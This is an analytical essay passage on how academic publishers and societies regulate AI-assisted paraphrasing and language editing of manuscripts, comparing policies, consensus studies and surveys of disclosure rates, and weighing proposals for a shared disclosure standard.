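It isn't obvious how *Consumer Economics* would treat the nurse researcher. Nobody could accuse her of washing a manuscript, because the original text was hers. Whether the AI "led" the rewriting depends on what "led" means. She decided to have the text rewritten and supplied every claim, but the model wrote every sentence, including those that state her conclusions.

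The table shows where each publisher puts its boundaries for help with wording.

| Publisher or body | No declaration needed | Accepted if declared | Discouraged or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary Research | All language improvement, even large changes of tone and form | Not specified for wording | AI writing beyond language improvement |
| PLOS, as Manusights reports | Spelling, grammar, rephrasing for clarity; translation, though PLOS recommends declaring it | Content that AI generated or revised | Fabricated research data |
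| Cambridge University Press | Basic language checks, single words, brief phrases | Generated or translated text | AI as an author |
| ICMJE | No exemption | Spelling and grammar; generated content, depending on context | AI as an author |
| Springer Nature | No exemption for copy editing | Polishing; extensive copy editing with human oversight | AI conclusions presented as human |
| *Consumer Economics*, as Yue reports | No exemption | Proofreading and language polishing | AI-led rewriting of core content |
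| BJPS | No exemption | Translation | Edits for readability or organisation |
| APS Press | No exemption | Grammar checks, if staff approve | Any change of style |

### Sorting the uses of AI

Publishers have tried to agree at least on names for the uses of AI they regulate. The STM Association, a trade body for academic publishers, convened a group that included staff from Elsevier, Wiley, Springer Nature and Cambridge. Its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) divides the use of AI in preparing a manuscript into nine activities. Three concern the text: refining its language, drafting it, and translating it. The other six are making illustrations, presenting data, making graphs of results, tidying code, finding references, and passing off AI output as original research data.

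The classification leaves each publisher to decide which of the nine activities to permit, which ones authors must declare to editors, and which ones they must declare to readers.

"Refinement" means improving the clarity of text that people mainly wrote, with tools such as spelling and grammar checkers. Under STM Association guidelines from 2023, authors need not disclose it. "Drafting" covers generating text from prompts and using AI to "significantly expand on or rewrite text", so it includes a full paraphrase. The nurse researcher, who wrote a complete paper before using the chatbot, therefore gets the same label as someone who gave it only ten notes.

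The label correctly shows who chose the final sentences, but not whether the author had already worked out what she thought, which was the main reason for treating paraphrasing more leniently than drafting from notes. If she had written her draft in Portuguese, the same model could have replaced every sentence and it would have counted as translation, a separate category. "Significantly" is also undefined, so two authors could honestly classify the same amount of rewording differently.

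ACNS, a learned society that publishes journals, classifies uses of AI partly by how new the ideas are. Authors need not disclose predictive typing. They may include AI text that describes widely known concepts if they specify where it is, check it and cite suitable sources. The society prohibits "new ideas + new text", where the AI supplies both. The policy thus distinguishes the source of an idea from the source of its wording, which AI detectors cannot do.

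### The astronomers' test

The American Astronomical Society built its journal rules on STM's nine activities and added worked cases, which most publishers leave out. *Author Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Preparation*, first posted on 9 September 2026, starts from a certificate that every author signs, stating that the manuscript is original work by its authors. The cases are meant to help authors decide when that is still true.

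One research society lets an author outline a scientific argument and have ChatGPT turn the outline into connected sentences. The author then edits the text until it is scientifically correct and conveys the intended meaning, and describes this process at the end of the article. The society also accepts a ChatGPT summary of somebody else's article, as long as the author checks that the summary is faithful and discloses the use of ChatGPT.

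In another case, an author asks ChatGPT for an introduction on some topic and pastes it in without reading it. That is unacceptable "whether or not the author discloses their LLM use".

The translation cases follow the same pattern. An author who writes a paragraph in Spanish may use ChatGPT to translate it, as long as the author discloses this and either the author or a co-author reads and corrects the English. It is not acceptable to paste in ChatGPT's translation without having anyone read it.

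The AAS bases its test on supervision. A language model may not generate even a small portion of a manuscript unsupervised, but it may generate a good deal with supervision. The German paragraph would be safer than the outline under a test based on the amount of AI text or the share of ideas that came from a person. The model translated only one paragraph in the German case, and every claim in it was the author's, whereas in the outline case it may have written every sentence of an argument that had never existed in full sentences before.

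The society doesn't list paraphrasing separately. It lies somewhere between editing for clarity, which the society lists as acceptable, and drafting, which it lists as needing extra caution. Both require supervision and disclosure, so an author doesn't have to decide whether her paraphrasing counts as editing or drafting. That is an advantage over rules that depend on whether a rewrite was extensive or significant.

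Requiring supervision also addresses the risk of errors more directly, because somebody has to look at the claims, and the experiments on certainty suggest that this is necessary. But a person can read a text and still miss its errors, especially since a sentence that has lost its hedges reads very well. AAS requires more than reading, because the text must convey the authors' intended meaning. However, it doesn't tell authors to compare the new version with the old one, which would show them whether the meaning had changed. When the AI writes from an outline, there is no old version to compare.

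An editor can't tell from a manuscript whether authors supervised an AI tool, so AAS depends on what they report. Authors must name the tool and what they used it for, although one of AAS's sample statements refers only to "machine learning tools". Another sample uses GAIDeT, the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy (2025), which breaks research and writing into tasks that a person might delegate to a model. This sample lists code optimisation, visualisation, and proofreading and editing as tasks delegated "under full human supervision". It also names the model and the person submitting the declaration, and states that the authors bear responsibility for the manuscript.

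A list of tasks is easier to compare across papers than a free-form sentence. But "proofreading and editing" is a single entry in that sample, so it could describe three corrected plurals or a reworded discussion section. The phrase about full supervision is part of the template, so careful and careless authors will submit the same wording.

The AMA Manual of Style, which the JAMA Network's editors use, has a sample statement that Jennifer Clare Ball of the JAMA Network quotes on the AMA Style Insider blog. In it, the authors name ChatGPT, its version and the date, and also confirm that the edits did not change what they had meant to convey. An author can't honestly sign this without comparing the paraphrase with her draft. The earlier PLOS rule that Enago quoted similarly required that statements of interpretation, results, conclusions and limitations in generated text represent the authors'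 own ideas.

Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, objects that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. He proposes that researchers keep a short record of these choices as they work, though he is mainly concerned with decisions about what to study. For a paraphrase, the original draft and a file of tracked changes would serve much the same purpose, and an author could keep both without extra writing.

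### What 53 editors could agree on

Most of these rules come from a publisher's staff or a society's officers. *Responsible use of large language models in manuscript authorship, peer review* (De Cassai, Dost and colleagues, 2026) describes RULE-AP, a project that instead sought agreement among the editors-in-chief of anaesthesia and pain journals. Of 147 eligible journals, 53 were represented. The project used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds so that the most senior or insistent ones don't dominate.

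The editors first answered open questions, and the organisers turned their answers into statements. In the next two rounds, the editors rated these statements from 1 to 9. A statement had strong consensus if at least 80% of editors rated it 7 or higher, the median was at least 8, and the ratings were tightly clustered. Ordinary consensus required 70% and a median of 7. The process produced 59 statements about authors, editors, reviewers and publishers.

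There was strong consensus that authors may use language models to improve "grammar, syntax, tone, and clarity", that it is inappropriate for a model to draft an entire manuscript or a section of one, and that humans must interpret the results and draw the conclusions. Authors must disclose all substantial uses. There was consensus, but not strong consensus, on an exemption for checking the spelling or punctuation of single words and short sentences.

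A full paraphrase changes syntax and tone and may improve clarity, so under the first of these statements it is language editing, which the editors allow. But under STM's classification, significantly rewriting a text is drafting. An editor who read RULE-AP using STM's definitions would conclude that a model had drafted the entire manuscript, which the same 53 people consider inappropriate. The two groups use similar words for different things, so neither is mistaken, but the difference matters most for paraphrasing.

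The editors also strongly agreed that a model may help draft the abstract if the authors verify it. This is a little surprising, because many readers see only the abstract and it has little room for qualifications, so authors should arguably be more careful there than in the methods section.

De Cassai and colleagues are more specific about translation than the astronomers. They say that at least one author, or a professional translator fluent in the target language, must confirm that the text is accurate. This addresses the problem that an author who needs the translation may not be able to judge it.

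De Cassai and colleagues present the result only as a record of what some editors think. Almost two-thirds of the eligible journals did not respond, the panel included no specialists in AI or ethics, and 36 of its 53 members took part in every round. Their views still matter because editors decide what to do with a disclosed paraphrase. The panel agreed that using a model should not count against a paper if the use is permitted, disclosed and supervised, though this too fell short of strong consensus.

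They also want a standard AI disclosure section in every paper, like the one for conflicts of interest. Some journals already have something similar. In October 2026, JMIR (2023), a publisher of digital health journals, began asking authors a dedicated question about generative AI at submission and publishing the answer with the article.

### Three verdicts on one paper

Suppose the nurse researcher could send her paper to Planetary Research, to an AAS journal or to APS Press, even though a study of nurses would be outside their scope. A model has paraphrased every sentence. She compared each one with her draft, restored the hedges and disclosed what she did. The first row of the table shows how the three rules apply to that paper, and the other two rows show how they would apply if she had acted differently.

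| What she did | Planetary Research | AAS | APS Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full paraphrase, checked against the draft, disclosed | Acceptable; she didn't need to disclose it | Acceptable | Not publishable, because a model changed the style |
| Full paraphrase, pasted in unread, disclosed | No disclosure needed, but she answers for every word | Unacceptable | Not publishable |
| Chatbot corrected the grammar only, not disclosed | Acceptable | Breach of the disclosure rule | Breach of the disclosure rule |

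Journals and research societies treat a careful AI paraphrase differently because they have different ideas of what the author owes the reader. Planetary Research wants someone to be responsible for the words, so it would publish the paraphrase without comment. AAS wants someone to have supervised them, so it would publish the paraphrase with a statement. APS Press wants the author to have chosen them, so it would not publish the paraphrase.

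Whether she reads what the model wrote changes the verdict only under the AAS policy. That makes it the most sensible of the three for a report of an experiment, because an unnoticed false claim harms the reader of such a paper more than a borrowed turn of phrase does. The APS Press rule is easier to defend for a historical essay. But it would still allow a grammar correction that reversed a claim, like the one Claude Haiku made to the student's argument about self-driving cars, if the author disclosed the grammar check and nobody noticed the reversal.

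Correcting a few plurals, in the last row, is the most harmless use in the table, yet it breaks two of the three rules because she didn't disclose it. Few scientists would think to. RULE-AP's exemption for short spelling and punctuation checks would cover some cases like this, and Cambridge's exemption for basic language checking would probably cover all of them.

No verdict in the table depends on whether the paraphrase preserved the meaning. If she checked every sentence and still missed "we did not control for caffeine use", the verdict in the first row would be the same. Journals can still correct a misleading sentence after publication, but the rules on AI govern the process and leave the result to the author.

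### Penalties

Most of the penalties are for hiding the use of AI. AAS treats undisclosed use of generative AI, including for editing text, as fraudulent misrepresentation of original work, with penalties up to retraction and a ban on publishing in its journals. It puts plagiarism through an AI tool in the same category, even when unintentional. The guidelines have no lesser category for minor cases, though editors presumably would not ban someone for failing to disclose a punctuation fix.

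APS Press rejects a manuscript at any stage if its author failed to disclose AI use in the writing. BJPS may retract a paper for the same reason. The editors in RULE-AP treat any prohibited use as a serious breach and grounds for rejection or retraction, and deliberate deception about AI use as academic misconduct. ICMJE is milder, saying that nondisclosure "may require corrective action" and could count as misconduct in some circumstances. Under the PLOS rules that Enago quoted in April 2026, a journal could reject the paper, retract it, or publish a notice on it, and PLOS could inform the authors' institution.

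The clearest rules concern invented references. Polar Research permanently rejects a paper if reviewers find one, unless the authors can show that the reference is real. AAFP's *AI Best Practices*, written for authors in family medicine, also warns of rejection. A fabricated reference is easy to define and prove, since anyone can look for the article. None of these publishers sets a penalty for a lost hedge, which is harder to define and prove.

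Proving that someone concealed a paraphrase is difficult too. PLOS may run detection software on articles, according to Manusights, and RULE-AP accepts such tools as long as editors don't rely on them alone. BJPS has some of the firmest views on AI phrasing, but to protect authors' confidentiality it forbids referees and editors to share manuscripts with any AI, explicitly including the detector Pangram. They therefore have to recognise AI phrasing by reading.

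Editors therefore have to rely on authors' honesty, and journals give authors different incentives to be honest. Jackson and colleagues promise no penalty, so an author has little reason to hide a paraphrase. At BJPS, an author who discloses that a model reworked her prose is more likely to be rejected before any referee has read her argument, while one who says nothing risks a retraction only if somebody can show that she used a model.

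## What researchers disclose, and whether the rules change behaviour

Authors may not disclose an AI paraphrase because they fear rejection or because they don't know the journal expects them to. Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) reports a survey of more than 2,600 researchers worldwide. About 45% used AI to edit their research write-ups, and 74% were unsure what AI use they should disclose. About 44% worried that disclosure would harm how others saw their work, and only 36% kept records of their AI use.

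Confusion about the disclosure rules can lead researchers to hide their AI use. One respondent tried to make sure that theirs was "undetectable as I'm not sure what to disclose".

In 2025 the journal *Nature* polled 5,000 researchers on which uses of AI they accept. According to Library Learning Space (2025), they generally thought it acceptable to use a chatbot to help prepare a manuscript. Relatively few said they had done so, and those who had often hadn't disclosed it. But researchers were split on whether it is OK for AI to write science papers, according to the headline of *Nature*'s own report.

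Surveys like these record attitudes better than they measure behaviour. People with strong views about AI are probably more likely to answer, and they include both enthusiasts and opponents, so it is hard to say which way this biases the results. The 45% is also a share of researchers, not of papers, and may include someone who once had a chatbot fix a few grammar mistakes as well as someone who has every manuscript paraphrased.

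Respondents may also describe themselves as more careful than they are. In the Oxford survey, 80% said they always cross-check AI output for reliability. If the same people answered the question about records, at least four in ten respondents say they always check but keep no record of what they used. The survey did not observe their checking, and the experiments with editors suggest that even people who check sincerely can miss a dropped hedge when the sentence reads smoothly.

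### What authors tell medical journals

Two groups of medical journals have asked authors directly whether they used AI. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) examined 25,114 research manuscripts submitted to 49 journals between April and November 2024, just after BMJ Group made it compulsory to disclose and describe any use of AI. Only 5.7% of the submissions disclosed AI use.

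The rate was lower still at 13 JAMA Network journals. Perlis and colleagues found that 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted between August 2023 and October 2025 disclosed AI use, according to MedPage Today's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026). The share rose from 1.71% at the start of the period to 5.97% at the end.

Most of these authors used AI to improve their English. At JAMA, 67.7% of the disclosed uses were for correcting or refining language and 5.5% were for drafting. At BMJ, AlFayyad and colleagues found that 87% of those who disclosed using AI had used it to improve their writing.

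The JAMA percentages for particular uses depend on how authors' answers were sorted. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, an earlier analysis by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues that stopped in May 2025, put language and editing at 50.0% of uses. It used a language model, Llama 3.3, to sort the answers. For the figure to reach 67.7% five months later, practically every new disclosure would have had to be about language, so the researchers probably changed their categories. Neither version has a category for paraphrasing, so a reworded discussion section and a corrected comma could both count as refining language.

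Published papers usually contain even fewer disclosures. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, searched the acknowledgments of 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open* and found 15 that disclosed a language model's help with the writing. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found 76 such disclosures in 75,172 papers from many fields. Two smaller studies, *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (one field) and *Lexical Diffusion* (one ophthalmology journal), found higher rates.

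| Source | Papers | Where the disclosure appeared | Share disclosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 submissions to BMJ Group journals | Answer at submission | 5.7% |
| MedPage Today | More than 105,000 submissions to JAMA Network journals | Answer at submission | 3.3% |
| *Lexical Diffusion* | 633 articles in *Ophthalmology Science* | Published article | 4.4% |
| *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements* | 2,046 medical education articles | Published article | 2.5% |
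| Wolfrath and colleagues | 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open* | Acknowledgments | 0.2% |
| He and Bu | 75,172 articles published since 2023 | Methods or acknowledgments | 0.1% |

Authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions to *JAMA Network Open*, the highest rate of any journal in the earlier JAMA analysis, but only 0.2% of its published articles acknowledged AI help with writing. Some of the difference comes from how Wolfrath and colleagues counted published articles. Their count started in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and left out uses such as writing code for the analysis. They also searched for models by name, so they would have missed a vague reference to "an AI tool".

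### Why honest authors disclose less than they use

Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that a model had reworded about 31% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, more than five times the share of BMJ submissions that disclosed AI use that year. Perlis told MedPage Today that AI use is "absolutely underreported". AlFayyad and colleagues suggest that authors either deliberately left out their AI use or didn't know what to report.

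But the two figures would differ even if every author told the truth. Estimates based on vocabulary include polished abstracts, while many journals exempt at least some polishing from disclosure. The submitting author also answers for all the co-authors and may not know that one of them ran the discussion through a chatbot. BMJ manuscripts had between eight and nine authors on average. The submitting author may even have forgotten their own use of AI, since Zindulka and colleagues found that after a week people misremember which wording was their own.

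Suppose a model reworded 30 of every 100 submissions. If the rules exempted half of those uses, and one in five of the remaining authors had forgotten or never knew, there would be 12 honest disclosures. With these made-up numbers, innocent explanations could account for much of the gap between 31% and 5.7%, but not all of it.

The two measures also identify partly different papers. Wolfrath and colleagues ran a commercial detector, Originality.AI, on the same *JAMA Network Open* articles to find those likely to contain more than 10% AI-generated text. It flagged 11.3% of the articles from March 2025, compared with 0–2.2% a month before such tools became popular. It flagged only six of the 15 articles whose authors had disclosed using AI. The other nine may have had light editing that fell below the threshold, or the detector may have missed them. Authors may also disclose uses that don't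 affect the prose, such as help with statistics. The ratio of estimated to disclosed use therefore doesn't measure the rate of dishonesty.

Researchers have some reason to fear disclosing AI use. *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which disclosure reduced trust in the work. At JAMA, disclosure was more common in manuscripts rejected or withdrawn before review than in those accepted or sent back for revision. This doesn't show that editors penalised disclosure, because researchers with weaker papers may use more AI or be more careful to report it. Researchers in countries where English isn't an official language also disclosed more often, so any penalty for disclosure would fall more heavily on them.

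### Did journal policies slow AI writing?

He and Bu mainly asked whether journals with an AI policy saw less growth in AI-assisted writing. Their study, which later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, covers 5,114 highly ranked journals and about 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. They collected the journals' AI policies in January 2025 and classified them with the help of language models. Of the journals, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI writing, two allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy that He and Bu could find.

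He and Bu estimated AI use from the adjectives in abstracts from journals with and without an AI policy. Use rose steeply from 2023 in both groups, and its monthly growth didn't differ significantly between them. Three other ways of measuring AI text gave similar trends. He and Bu conclude that the policies have failed to restrain AI writing or make it transparent.

The conclusion about whether policies restrain AI use is weaker than it sounds. Nearly all the policies allow AI writing as long as authors disclose it, so authors who comply have no reason to use less AI. AI use could grow as fast at a journal with perfect compliance as at other journals. He and Bu's method also can't separate permitted polishing from forbidden drafting, and there were too few outright bans to study separately.

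The study also lacks the dates when journals adopted their policies. A journal that introduced a rule in December 2024 counts as having a policy throughout, although almost all its papers in the sample predate the rule. When He and Bu collected the policies again in October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. Errors like these make journals with and without policies look more alike than they are. Journals also choose whether to have a policy. If the editors who received the most AI text wrote rules first, those rules could have slowed its growth without making their journals look better than the rest.

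A researcher who knew when each journal adopted its rule could compare disclosure before and after. If disclosure rose from 0.1% to 1.1% of papers at journals that adopted a rule, and from 0.1% to 0.4% over the same months at journals that didn't, the estimated effect would be 1.0 minus 0.3, or 0.7 percentage points. The subtraction removes changes common to both groups, but it still assumes that disclosure would have changed by the same amount in both if neither had adopted a rule.

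Wang raised the problem of dates in a letter to the journal. In *Reply to Wang* (2026), He and Bu answer that they had acknowledged the problem and never meant to estimate how adopting a policy affects a particular journal. They were asking whether the present policies, taken together, had produced restraint or public transparency. That fairly describes their data, but the words "fail to curb" in the original paper's title invite a causal reading.

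He and Bu's evidence on transparency is stronger, because most of the policies call for disclosure. The share of papers with a public disclosure of AI use rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. They calculate that about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for each one that disclosed it. The ratio is rough, because it compares a statistical estimate with a count and leaves out disclosures in cover letters and submission forms. They reply that a disclosure readers can't see gives them no transparency, which is true, though an editor may still have used it.

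He and Bu suggest that policies may be encouraging some authors to disclose AI use, since two-thirds of the papers with disclosures came from journals with an AI policy. But about 70% of the journals had one. If those journals also published roughly 70% of the papers, we would expect about two-thirds of disclosures to come from them even if policies made no difference. With only 76 disclosures, a modest effect could easily go undetected.

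### A disclosure from a study of nurses

In *Work Engagement, Burnout, and Self-Care Index Scores* (October 2026), Bellali, Karagkounis and colleagues report a survey of 586 nurses and nurse assistants at six Greek hospitals. Their disclosure of AI use is much fuller than most. They say they used ChatGPT to restructure language, check consistency, and draft and refine revised text, including "the wording used to present and discuss the reported findings". They used Grammarly for grammar, clarity and style. They used neither tool to collect the data or run the main analyses.

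They also admit that they could not reliably say which versions of ChatGPT they had used, because they worked on the manuscript over a long period in 2025 and 2026 without keeping a complete log. They declined to guess. Some journals ask for the version, and an author in the same position might be tempted to name the latest one.

Importantly, this statement discloses that a model helped to word the interpretation as well as the methods. But it doesn't identify the sentences, or say whether ChatGPT paraphrased the researchers' own or drafted new ones. The paper warns several times that its results do not show cause and effect. Readers can't tell from the statement whether those warnings came from the researchers, a referee or ChatGPT, or whether an earlier draft made any claim more or less cautiously.

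Bellali and colleagues say that they critically reviewed all the AI-assisted text, independently verified it "where appropriate", and take full responsibility for it. They don't say who checked what, or against which earlier text. There is no reason to doubt them, but a careless team could have written the same statement, and the same is true of the astronomers' sample statement.

The missing version number matters less for rewording than it would if ChatGPT had analysed the data. Another team would need the version to have any hope of repeating an analysis, but even the exact model and prompt might produce different wording on a second attempt.

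*The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found that disclosures in these journals usually name the tool, accept responsibility and describe the use superficially. The study calls this "safe" disclosure and suggests that it may be more performative than informative. Editors would like more detail. One editor interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* praised an author for disclosing that they had used AI to suggest paraphrases of their own text and ideas for the structure of two sections. The author added that they had not taken every suggestion and had reviewed and adapted the AI-generated content.

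### Forms, drafts and a common standard

A dedicated question about AI use at submission is the easiest remedy to introduce, and it probably helps. Disclosure rates were 3.3% and 5.7% in the two sets of journals that asked, far above the 0.1% that He and Bu found in published papers, although the papers and the kinds of AI use differed. Both rates are still low, so adding a question isn't enough.

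Asking authors more detailed questions may produce better disclosures. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, built a form that asks authors how they used AI and turns their answers into a statement. They had 31 academic authors write one disclosure with the form and another without it. The statements made with the form were 127 characters longer on average and met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness. Authors felt no less comfortable with them, and preferred being able to edit the generated text. But a complete statement can still be wrong, and authors who fill in a form at the end of a project may remember their AI use as poorly as they would with a blank text box.

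Records made during the work avoid that problem. *Disclosure is not documentation* proposes a framework for keeping them and observes that journals' current policies are only partly worked out in practice. However, a full chat log can run to hundreds of pages, may contain confidential data, and doesn't show which of the model's suggestions the author accepted. The Oxford survey found that the researchers who had benefited most from AI, whom it calls "frustrated trailblazers", were the most worried about the administrative burden of disclosure.

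Two files would give an editor most of the useful information about a paraphrase, the last draft before the model was used and the first version after the author had finished checking the output. Software can compare them in seconds, and an editor who doubts a claim can see how it changed. The files wouldn't show whether the model or the author made a given change, and a dishonest author could fabricate the earlier draft afterwards, but they would still be more useful than the model's version number.

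An international group is trying to replace the many rules with one reporting standard. The group grew out of the World Conference on Research Integrity and has the support of the International Science Council, the STM Association, COPE and the Global Young Academy. It consulted on its second set of proposals from July to October 2026 and plans to refine a draft, the "Vancouver Standard", by early 2027.

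*Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) proposes that authors disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. Under the proposal, authors should ask whether a colleague in their field would reasonably need to know about the use to understand the research or judge its reliability. Many small uses can add up to one worth disclosing, which closes the loophole in Cambridge's exemption for brief phrases.

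Spellchecking, grammar correction and polishing would generally be exempt, as minor uses that don't affect meaning. As with the PLOS exemption for rephrasing, an author has to compare her polished text with the original to know whether it qualifies.

For uses above the threshold, the group proposes 18 categories. Drafting and translation each have their own, while "editing or rewriting" share one. The STM classification, which McNeice also helped to write, had grouped significant rewriting with drafting, so the nurse researcher's paraphrase would move from being classed with drafting to being classed with editing. The new category recognises that she wrote a draft, but it would also group her with someone who only had a few sentences edited.

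Weaver and colleagues are also considering whether to require a statement from everyone, including authors with nothing to disclose. At present, authors who say nothing may have used no AI, thought their use too minor to mention, hidden it, or never considered the matter. A compulsory statement would at least make them consider it, and journals already require one for conflicts of interest. But it would add work and single out AI, and it might soon feel obsolete. The suggested wording is "The authors did not use any AI that meets the threshold for disclosure." Since polishing falls below the threshold, readers still couldn't tell whether a paper had been polished with AI.

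The group is undecided about how much detail authors should give about their checking. Its examples range from one sentence saying that the authors reviewed all AI-generated content to a statement of which author compared the cited studies with the original publications. Records could go in a public repository, be available on request, or stay private unless there is an investigation. For a paraphrase, making them available on request seems about right, because few readers would want the draft but an editor with doubts would need it.

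### Is routine editing worth declaring?

One could object that if nearly everyone edits with AI, a statement saying so tells readers almost nothing. Information theory gives a way to put a number on this. A statement that is true of a share *p* of papers carries

I = log₂(1/p)

bits of information, so the result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit. If 89% of biomedical papers contain some AI wording, as Holzwarth and colleagues estimated for December 2025, then "we used AI to improve the language" carries about 0.17 bits. A truthful statement that no AI had touched the text would carry about 3.2. A universal rule would add a nearly identical sentence to most papers, and might teach readers to skip the section where somebody discloses that a model wrote the conclusions.

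Disclosure also has drawbacks. Matsubara describes authors who fear being judged more harshly if they disclose AI use in a well-polished manuscript, but also fear an editor asking why they didn't use it if their English is awkward. In a letter in *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, the writer asks whether scientists have agreed on what meaningful and appropriate use of AI is, and doubts that anyone can use disclosures to judge how AI affects the validity of research until scientists agree.

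Defenders of broad disclosure answer that exemptions are part of the problem. In Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, a commentator named Glynn argues that publishers should stop exempting "light editing" because nobody can say where it ends. If everyone had to disclose, authors wouldn't have to guess whether their use was exempt, and admitting to AI help would no longer single anyone out. Perlis adds that answering a disclosure question makes authors at least briefly consider that they remain responsible for the text. That seems likely, but nobody has tested whether it makes them check the text more carefully.

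In *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, Leung (2026) gives a better reply to the point about information, arguing that authors should disclose what the tool did, where they applied it and who verified the results, so that reviewers know where to spend their limited time. The figure of 0.17 bits is for the stock sentence, and a more specific disclosure can provide much more information.

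The objection still seems right for correcting plurals, since there is nothing useful to add, but it isn't right for a full paraphrase. The nurse researcher could write, for example, "ChatGPT paraphrased the whole manuscript; the first author compared every sentence with her draft, restored 14 qualifications, and will supply the draft on request." A careless author could copy that sentence too, but an editor could ask her for the draft.
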